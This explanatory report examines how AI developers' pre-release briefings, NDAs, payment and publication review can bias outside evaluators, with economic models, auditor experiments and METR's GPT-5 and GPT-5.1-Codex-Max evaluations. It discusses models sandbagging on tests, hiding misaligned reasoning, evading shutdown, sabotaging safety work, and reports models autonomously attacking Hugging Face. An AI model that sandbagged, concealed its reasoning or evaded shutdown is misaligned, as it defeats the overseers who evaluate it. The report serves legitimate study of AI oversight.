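# Pre-release briefings by AI developers and the independence of outside assessors

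## What is a pre-release briefing, and who receives one?

A pre-release briefing is information about a new model that an AI developer gives to selected outsiders before the public can use the model. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others that build "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. The outsiders include people who test models for dangerous abilities, people who maintain benchmarks (fixed sets of problems used to score models), journalists, and people who forecast how fast the technology will advance. This report uses the word *assessor* for all of them because the public relies on their published judgment.

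A briefing can be a video call, a folder of test results, a login for an unreleased model or a page of instructions for testing it. It usually comes with conditions on what the recipient may publish and when. Companies in many industries brief reviewers early, but the practice matters more in AI because the findings can bear on whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and because few people outside the developer can check them.

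### From internal tests to launch day

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 followed the usual order of events. A developer's staff first test successive saved versions of a model, called checkpoints. The results inform decisions about whether the model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its makers intend, before most of OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI also concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its risk framework.

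The next group is the evaluators, the organisations that test models or review a developer's safety practices. There are few of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private ones, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to two checkpoints of the earlier GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. It also tested Astra before release, and Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability.

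A week is a fairly typical allowance for testing a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists seven days for METR with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5, and three working days for the UK institute with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An AI model did most of the research for the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers complained that they get days where they once had weeks, and that several testing teams often have to share one usage-capped connection to the model.

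Governments may also get early access. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. It is hard to know how the scheme works in practice, because the White House finalised it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models the scheme covers was unclear.

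Developers usually brief journalists in the last days before a release. On 1 September a company spokesperson told reporters in a briefing that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also sent news organisations a draft of its launch announcement under embargo, which meant they could see it early if they agreed not to publish before a set time. A later Fortune (2026) story showed that some scores changed between that draft and the published page.

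Selected users get previews at about the same point. On launch day, a limited set of organisations had Astra, while ordinary paying customers waited a few more days, according to The Next Web (2026). Anyone who posts first impressions of a model that others cannot yet try is doing an assessor's job for a day or two, even though these users are not professional assessors.

On launch day the developer publishes an announcement and a system card, the document in which it reports its tests and safety measures, often with a summary of what outside evaluators found. The two can leave different impressions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with the model's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In the system card, OpenAI warned that this result might be inflated, because on one task Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled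 a different published flaw, and used that to break in. A reporter on deadline may well miss this warning, which takes time to find. The system card can also change after launch. OpenAI amended Astra's twice in the following three weeks to clarify its alignment tests and correct its scores on a health benchmark, among other changes.

Outsiders can test the model the public has only after launch, when they can use an ordinary account and don't need anyone's permission. Their results are the first that the developer has no say over, but they arrive after the first wave of coverage.

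### Five things a developer can hand over

People in the field tend to call everything a developer gives an assessor "access". The term covers five things that are better kept separate, because each can go wrong in a different way.

Access in the strict sense means being able to run the model. There are several levels of access: the same interface that customers will get, the same model without its filters, a "helpful-only" version that answers even harmful requests, or a view of the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. The developer chooses the level of access, the number of days it lasts, and the checkpoint to be tested. That checkpoint may differ from the version the developer releases, so even a careful assessor may test a model that the public never uses.

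Facts about the model include how the company trained it, what its own tests found and what went wrong along the way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "select evaluation results" among the things the company gives evaluators. An assessor can rarely verify such results and cannot see the ones left out. Facts from the company can still support good work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders could have repeated that experiment, but OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results, changed the procedure in response to their comments, and published its reasons where it rejected a recommendation.

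*Private guidance* is advice on how to test, interpret or describe a model. METR (2026) received a setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, that OpenAI had written for third-party assessors. Such a guide is useful because a poor setup can make a strong model look weak, but it also lets the developer influence the measurement. Guidance to journalists is looser and concerns wording more than test settings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in a briefing that Astra might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and Axios used the idea in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

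Money is the most familiar worry. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or in credits for running its models, though some decline. The company says that payment never depends on the result. That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but an organisation whose budget for next year assumes another contract still has a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI. Credits matter even to those who turn down cash, because testing has become expensive. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw, needed for a hard hacking test, can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

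Permission to publish is the least visible of the five. Assessors who test unreleased models normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing specified information. Many also accept publication review, which gives the developer the right to read, redact or approve their text before it appears. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs, the assessor's own work based on them, and the terms of the contract are all confidential. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause requires written approval before publication and does not limit the review to those purposes. Other terms exempt research results from the publicly available version, so the release date matters a great deal to an assessor with unfavorable findings.

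### What assessors produce, and why they need private information

Evaluators write technical reports that go first to the developer, which uses the findings to decide on release and may then cite them to support its own view. For instance, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and added that METR's testing had produced findings consistent with that judgment. Regulators are becoming readers as well. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028.

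Benchmark makers produce scores, which spread more widely than any report. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, found that Astra beat the benchmark's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* used that result to argue that OpenAI's capability claims were "not marketing alone". Forecasters use the same scores to estimate dates and probabilities, which governments and funders can use in their plans. Because assessors rely on one another's work, a bias introduced through one briefing can reach people who have never heard of the assessor that received it.

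Briefings are useful for safety questions because much of the relevant evidence isn't available through the public interface. For some other purposes, such as judging how well a model writes code, testing the public version with a customer account is enough.

A released model refuses many questions about viruses, which hides its unfiltered behaviour. An assessor who counts the refusals learns about the safeguards, which a determined user may get around, but very little about what the model knows. To measure that knowledge, SecureBio needed the helpful-only version of Astra and checkpoints with the filters off. Training methods are similarly hidden. METR points out that a model's chain of thought is useful evidence of misbehaviour only if the developer has not trained the model to keep its reasoning looking clean. Nobody can tell from the finished text whether the developer has done this.

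In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no person directing them, according to Fortune. Testing only at release comes too late for harm of this kind. After the attack, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a capable misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have given evaluators no access to a developer's live internal systems. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside their companies, but OpenAI's pilot looked much more restrictive than what it had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

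### Four questions about independence

Almost every assessor claims to be independent, but the word is vague. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to repeat the tests and continue their work over time. To apply this definition to a particular case, readers can ask who chose the assessor, who pays, who controls the text, and who decides whether the assessor is invited back.

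For an evaluator that accepts OpenAI's standard terms, including payment, the answer to all four questions is "the developer." A newspaper reporter on an embargoed call is more independent. The newspaper pays the reporter and the editor controls the text, but the company sets the publication time and chooses whom to invite, both to this call and to the next. Someone who buys an ordinary account after launch and publishes the results doesn't depend on the developer in any of these ways. Government institutes are an unusual case. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, but its access can depend on others. The US government had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with it, and dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

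Of the four questions, the one about the next invitation is the easiest to overlook, because no contract contains the answer. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." This is *access dependence*, the assessor's need for the developer's continued goodwill to do future work. It can influence assessors even if the developer has never threatened them or cut a sentence from their work.

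An assessor's dependence on the developer also grows with the quality of the information. An assessor who signs no agreement may publish anything, but starts late, tests only the filtered model, and knows nothing about its training or incidents. One who accepts the briefing can answer the questions that matter most for safety, but comes to depend on access that only the developer can give and may withhold next time. Wall Street analysts were once in much the same position with the companies whose shares they rated, until regulators introduced two reforms in the early 2000s. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject wants better access for AI assessors, but this will make them more dependent on developers unless someone else decides who gets it.

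## How can a truthful briefing bias an honest assessor?

An honest assessor who hears only true statements can still publish a misleading report. This can happen in four ways. The developer can choose which facts to share. The assessor can drop or soften a finding to keep future access. A suggested number, or loyalty to a client, can shift the assessor's judgment without the assessor noticing. Several assessors can make the same mistake because they all relied on the same developer. Most of the evidence comes from economic theory and from experiments on auditors and students, so it is better evidence of what can happen to AI assessors than of how often it does. The AI examples below use invented numbers.

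### Selected evidence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that a sceptical audience can force a seller with hidden evidence to reveal all of it. Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and can prove it, but can't fake it. If only developers with models above 0.8 published their numbers, the audience would expect the other models to average 0.4. Developers with models between 0.4 and 0.8 would then do better by publishing. That would lower the average of the remaining models to 0.2, so developers with models above 0.2 would publish too, and so on down to the worst model. Economists call this "unravelling". Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students who decide whether to reveal their grades.

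Unravelling requires an audience that knows the developer has evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers nevertheless withhold information such as earnings forecasts. The answer, as Smith explains it, is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

The same is true of a developer that may or may not have run a particular safety test. Say it has evidence with probability *p*, and stays silent if the result is below some threshold *t*. An audience that hears nothing has to weigh two possibilities. With probability 1 − *p* the developer has no evidence, and the model's expected safety is 0.5. With probability *pt* the developer is hiding a result somewhere between 0 and *t*, which averages *t*/2. The audience's expectation is therefore

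[(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A developer whose result is *t* must do equally well by disclosing it or withholding it, so *t* equals this expectation, which gives *t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)). The threshold is about 0.41 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.24 when *p* is 0.9. Even when the audience is 99% sure that the developer has run the test, the developer withholds results below about 0.09.

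If *p* is 0.5, a developer whose model scores 0.1 can therefore stay silent, and the audience will estimate the score at 0.41. The audience makes the same estimate for developers that really haven't run the test, although their models average 0.5. A fully rational audience's estimates are correct on average, but they overrate some models and underrate others.

A trusting audience does worse. If it keeps its estimate at 0.5 when the developer is silent, the developer will hide everything below 0.5. The audience then overrates models by *p*/8 on average, which is 0.06 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. So the more a developer knows, the more it can mislead an audience that doesn't ask what is missing.

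Real audiences seem to be too trusting, at least at first. In a simple laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders reported good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Outside the laboratory, film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. Camerer and Lovallo observe, in a paper on these releases, that such films tend to be worse than average. But across 1,303 films, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% more box-office revenue. Studios don't choose these films at random, so some of that difference may have other causes.

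An assessor who receives a folder of test results faces this problem once for every test left out. Twelve good results look impressive to someone who doesn't know that the developer ran twenty tests. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) argues that AI suppliers can profit by highlighting favourable benchmarks and under-reporting limitations.

Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. OpenAI, for example, warned in its system card that Astra's perfect hacking score might be inflated. Laboratories can also have reasons for silence other than looking good. In Ding's model (*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, 2026), a laboratory that warns about a dangerous capability also signals its research progress, and a rival may respond by speeding up.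 The most advanced laboratories in the model lose most from this, so they withhold more reports.

Knowing which tests exist would help an assessor a great deal, even without the results, because it pushes *p* towards 1 and makes silence about the results informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a contract clause that would have this effect. The developer could block publication of an evaluator's findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the work, so readers could draw their own conclusions from the missing report.

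### What a damaging finding costs the assessor

Suppose the assessor has found something bad. Publishing it has a value *b* to the assessor, which includes reputation and the good it does the public. Publishing raises the chance of losing future access by *q*, and that access is worth *V* to the assessor. The assessor publishes only if *b* > *qV*.

An evaluator might value continued access at $2 million and publishing a particular finding at $150,000. If it thinks publication adds 5 percentage points to its risk of exclusion, the expected cost is $100,000 and it publishes. At 10 points, the expected cost is $200,000 and it doesn't. A few unanswered emails after its last critical report might be enough to raise its estimate from 5 points to 10.

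The evaluator withholds the moderately bad findings. If the values of its damaging findings are spread evenly between zero and $500,000, it withholds 20% of them when *q* is 5% and 40% when *q* is 10%. In both cases it still publishes the most alarming findings, so the public may take them as proof that it speaks freely. The evaluator can make the same calculation about a single adjective or caveat, and a change that small is much harder to spot than a missing report.

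Good intentions can make the problem worse. An evaluator that sincerely believes its future tests will prevent a disaster puts a very high value on *V*, and can tell itself that one awkward paragraph isn't worth the risk. The small number of developers adds to the pressure. Kalkar and colleagues point out that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. An evaluator that loses access to OpenAI, for example, loses a large part of its field.

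However, *b* can vary. Once a model is public, anyone with an account may find the same flaw, and an evaluator that missed or buried it will look foolish. Evaluators are therefore most tempted to stay silent about findings that outsiders can't reproduce, such as those that depend on an unfiltered version of the model or on training records.

Access can bias the published record even if no assessor does this calculation. If a developer starts with five strict assessors and five lenient ones, and drops a fifth of the remaining strict ones after each release, fewer than two strict assessors will be left after five releases, alongside all five lenient ones. The average report will then be more favorable to the developer, even though every assessor is sincere.

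Nobody outside the developers can say how large *q* is for AI assessors. Auditing offers a partial guide, since companies choose and pay the accountants who check their books. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They concede that there is only indirect evidence that fear of dismissal lowers the quality of audits. They also note that a large firm may not need any one client, but the career of the partner in charge depends on keeping that client. The same could be true of the person who manages the OpenAI account at an evaluator. Finance has the same dispute about whether bank analysts serve investors or, as Columbia Business School puts it, "try to preserve access to management".

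### Judgments that drift towards the client

The inequality assumes that assessors know what they are giving up. But according to the theory of "moral seduction" that Moore and colleagues present in the 2006 article, most professionals with a conflict of interest don't notice the pressure as it builds, and honestly believe their slanted conclusions. For example, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are engaged in a cover-up together. Similarly, an AI evaluator that accepts three days of testing without complaint may find it awkward to call three days inadequate in its next report.

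The 2006 article presents a theory supported by a review of earlier research. Three of its four writers later published an experiment, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). They gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five short accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an investor considering buying into it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

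Eight percentage points is a modest difference, and it could be a fluke. If the role had no effect, a difference this large would still appear by chance about one time in 27 (p = .037). The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference was not statistically significant. But the pressure in the experiment was about as weak as it could be. There was no client, nobody had to justify an answer, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had also just come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron, so they had good reason to be careful.

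In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they are paid to. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. Afterwards each agent gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted their estimates, the sellers' agents guessed that it had raised them by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents that it had lowered them by $0.13 million.

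The method of payment made no significant difference to these private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients, as did agents who profited from the price or hoped for more business. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But it suggests that OpenAI's promise never to tie payment to results, though worth having, doesn't remove the bias that comes from working for a client and knowing what that client would like to hear.

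However, *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* reports that the bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to serve the group's goals. An evaluator whose staff care more about their colleagues' opinion than the developer's may therefore resist the bias better than the auditor experiments imply.

A number can also influence assessors who feel no loyalty to the developer. People who have just seen a figure tend to give estimates close to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Experts are susceptible too. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes research by Northcraft and Neale in which changing a house's listing price had a large effect on what professional estate agents thought the house was worth.

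Warnings may not help much either. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the figures were 422 million and 141 million. Some students also read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The high figures produced much higher answers than the low ones, and the warnings made no significant difference.

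An evaluator might find an anchor like this in a developer's briefing notes. Suppose the evaluator's own tests suggest that a model would help a novice with 30% of the steps in a dangerous procedure, while the developer's notes say 10%. If reading the notes moves the evaluator's estimate a third of the way toward the developer's, it publishes 23%. That could be an improvement if the developer's figure came from careful work. But if 10% was the lowest of several estimates the developer could have defended, the published figure partly reflects the developer's choice of evidence, and readers can't separate that from the evaluator's own judgment.

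### Five reports from one source

Readers naturally trust a conclusion more when several assessors agree on it. How much more depends on whether the assessors would have made the same mistakes. If *n* assessors are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, together they are worth

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent assessors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each report has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* independent reports has a variance of σ²/*n*, but correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. Five assessors with *ρ* = 0.6 are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7.

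A correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance in each assessor's error comes from something they share. In AI, that shared source might be a faulty setup guide, an early checkpoint that behaves differently from the released model, or an incomplete account of how the company trained the model. Five organisations that rely on the same flawed source may all test carefully and still reach the same wrong answer.

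The formula can understate the harm from briefings because it treats the shared error as random, as likely to hurt the developer as to help it. If every briefing favours the developer, adding more assessors does not remove that bias from the average. However, briefings do not account for all of *ρ*. Assessors read the same research and use the same benchmarks, so their errors would be correlated anyway. If *ρ* is 0.2 without a briefing, five assessors are worth 2.8 independent ones, and a shared briefing that raises *ρ* to 0.6 reduces that to about 1.5.

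### The case for briefings

Assessors who get no briefing also make mistakes, often bigger ones. An evaluator new to a model might give it too little time on each hacking task and measure a 20% success rate. If the evaluator then corrects the time limit using the developer's setup guide, a second run might give 55%. The private guidance would make the published result more accurate and the model look more dangerous. Without it, the public would get an independent but falsely reassuring result.

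Briefings can also reveal weaknesses that an outsider would take months to find or would never find. A developer knows which training runs went wrong, which safeguards failed in internal use and what its own tests barely cover. An assessor who starts from that list can spend a week of access on the most likely problems. Auditors who sold consulting to their clients used to argue similarly that they understood complicated accounts better because they knew the business from the inside. The scandals that followed damaged the argument's reputation, but it has some merit, because the people who know a system best usually have some stake in it.

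Letting developers check a report for errors before publication can improve it without giving them control over it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests giving developers a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions of sensitive material, while the evaluator keeps the final say over the text. Developers may also be willing to give some warnings only in private. In Ding's theoretical model, adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a warning prompts a rival to speed up, provided the channel stays confidential. A developer that would say nothing in public about a dangerous capability might then tell a few people who can prepare defences.

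The shared-source formula shows how large these benefits must be to offset the loss of independence. If a briefing raises *ρ* from 0.2 to 0.6 among five assessors, as before, it must cut the error variance of each report by about 47% to leave someone who reads all five no worse off. A person who reads only one report gains from any cut at all. A briefing that produces a smaller cut therefore makes each report more accurate but the five together less accurate. A cut that large seems quite achievable for a hard test with a fiddly setup, but less likely for a general impression of a chatbot that anyone can try on launch day.

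Comparing assessors' estimates with later results can show whether a briefing informed or biased them. Their agreement with the developer isn't enough, because better information and bias would both move them towards the developer's view. Suppose people with ordinary accounts later find that a model completes 50% of a set of programming tasks. If assessors without a briefing had estimated 38% and those with one 52%, the briefing made the estimate more accurate. If the briefed group had estimated 65%, it made the estimate less accurate. A single release is weak evidence, but over many releases well-informed assessors should err in both directions, while biased assessors will mostly err in the direction that suits the developer.

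Developers want their models to score high for usefulness and low for danger, which allows a sharper test for bias. Better testing technique should raise both scores, because the same patience that helps an assessor get good code from a model also helps them get working cyberattacks. If briefed assessors consistently overestimate useful abilities and underestimate dangerous ones, better technique can't explain the pattern.

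An experiment would provide the cleanest evidence. A developer could give ten assessors identical access, randomly choose five to also receive its private guidance, and compare all ten assessments with later results. It could also have each assessor record an estimate before reading the briefing, which would show how far the briefing moved their estimates and whether it made them more accurate. The main obstacle is that many of the most important questions have no public answer later on. For good reason, ordinary users can't check how much an unfiltered model knows about viruses.

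### Does it help to declare the conflict?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that readers who learn that the developer paid the evaluator or gave it early access can allow for possible bias. Disclosure is popular partly because it requires little of anyone. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed restricting the consulting that audit firms could sell to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying, it settled for requiring companies to disclose the fees. Moore and colleagues observe in the 2006 article that this requirement did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

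*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can do harm. In its experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. The estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned money for guessing accurately. Some advisers were paid more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers disclosed the second arrangement to some estimators and hid it from the rest.

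| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average size of estimators' error |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| Paid for high guesses, hidden | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $6.69 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advice by another $4, but the estimators discounted it by less than an extra $2.50. According to the researchers, some advisers exaggerated because they expected the estimators to mark them down, and others may have felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had received fair warning.

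The result is a little less clear because students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer by accident. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second version with 261 people, using real house prices and keeping the same adviser for all four rounds so that advisers could earn or lose a reputation. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to declare it in their own handwriting suggested $255,000.

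Researchers still disagree about how far this applies in real life. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, conclude from another coin-jar experiment that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find benefits from disclosure, but argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

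The coin-jar advisers knew that they would profit from a wrong answer. An AI evaluator on a fixed fee does not have that incentive, so it is probably less prone to deliberate exaggeration. Readers of its report are more likely to share the estimators' difficulty in judging how much to adjust for a disclosure. They cannot tell from the statement that an evaluator "received pre-release access" whether to adjust the evaluator's risk estimate by one percentage point or twenty, or in which direction.

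A more useful disclosure would include the contents of the briefing: the setup guide, a list of the results the developer supplied, and the changes it asked for in the draft. Readers could then see which conclusions rely on the developer's word, and how many of the five agreeing reports rely on the same page of the briefing. Developers can fairly refuse to publish some of this, such as the details of a biological test. It is less clear why they would need to withhold the number of tests they ran or the number of sentences they asked an evaluator to change.

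## What do developers tell evaluators, and how does it enter their reports?

The best public record of what developers tell evaluators comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced models. In many of its reports, METR lists what the company supplied, explains how much say the company had over the text, and notes where a conclusion depends on what the company told it.

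METR first tested company models in March 2023, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes these tests as informal pilots under NDA, and METR later had to correct people who thought they were audits. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release decision. People in the field complained in 2024 that companies barely used outside evaluators, and METR's experience fits the complaint. The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. METR published its results on GPT-4o that August, almost three months after OpenAI launched the model.

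### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release, according to miclchen. It assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better successor, could help cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, by "replicating" (acquiring money and computers and evading shutdown), or by sabotaging work inside an AI company. METR concluded that such models were unlikely to pose a risk by speeding up research or by replicating.

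Testing alone could not support that conclusion, because the model might have been capable of more than it showed. It might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or OpenAI might have had a tool that made it much stronger. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model and how the company had trained it. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, and found that sandbagging was unlikely. But that evidence depended on the checklist too, since only OpenAI could say whether it had trained the model to keep signs of sandbagging out of its reasoning.

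OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a document not intended as formal oversight.

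That is probably right for METR's own conclusion, since METR had read the full answers. But readers lost part of the evidence they needed to judge whether OpenAI's answers supported that conclusion.

### What OpenAI vouched for in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's next evaluation for OpenAI was of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and sent its checklist the next day. It received a second checkpoint on 7 November and answers to the most critical questions on 10 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one, but said a day later that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review on 14 November.

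METR's main result was an estimated *time horizon* of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To draw a conclusion about risk from this result, METR relied on five assumptions that OpenAI had vouched for. It published a summary of what OpenAI told it and stated that it had not independently verified any of that information. The last column below gives the most relevant evidence that METR gathered itself.

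| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide information | Nobody had artificially suppressed its abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | No sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its abilities fitted the trend in computing power, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor | A time horizon in line with the trend |
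| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Two other test setups, which seemed to do worse |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI's safety work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety functions or let it perform security-critical ones without some human oversight | None on OpenAI's internal practices |
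| No OpenAI model would have a time horizon above 20 hours within six months | Confidential information | A projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 |

The qualifiers in the middle column limit what the assurances rule out. "No *direct* training pressure" does not exclude indirect pressure, such as training on examples written by another model whose reasoning OpenAI had cleaned up. The third assurance does not cover a technique that improves performance a good deal but not "drastically". "Some" human oversight could mean a careful review or a cursory approval. OpenAI may have been more precise in private, and METR says that it received more detail than it printed, but readers have only the summary.

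Confidential information can affect an evaluator's confidence in a published number, as it did with METR's 20-hour ceiling. METR estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving and projected a fast version of that trend six months ahead. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days before releasing them, a figure METR chose before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. The resulting projection was 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR raised to 20 hours to allow for other reasonable methods. Confidential information then made METR more confident that 20 hours was high enough. Outsiders can criticise the projection, but they can't tell how much METR's conclusion depended on the confidential information.

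METR also used its own judgment about method. One of the alternative setups in the table used OpenAI's Codex software as the "harness", which lets a model run commands and edit files. With Codex, METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, far below the result from its own harness, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. OpenAI advises evaluators to choose the harness that best fits the task. Here, relying on Codex would have understated what the model could do, so METR's independence improved the measurement.

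OpenAI again had to approve the text before publication. METR had an "informal understanding" that the company would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. To its credit, METR also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. An informal understanding matters most when the findings are bad, and neither this evaluation nor the one of GPT-5 produced findings bad enough to test it.

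### When the tests stop giving answers

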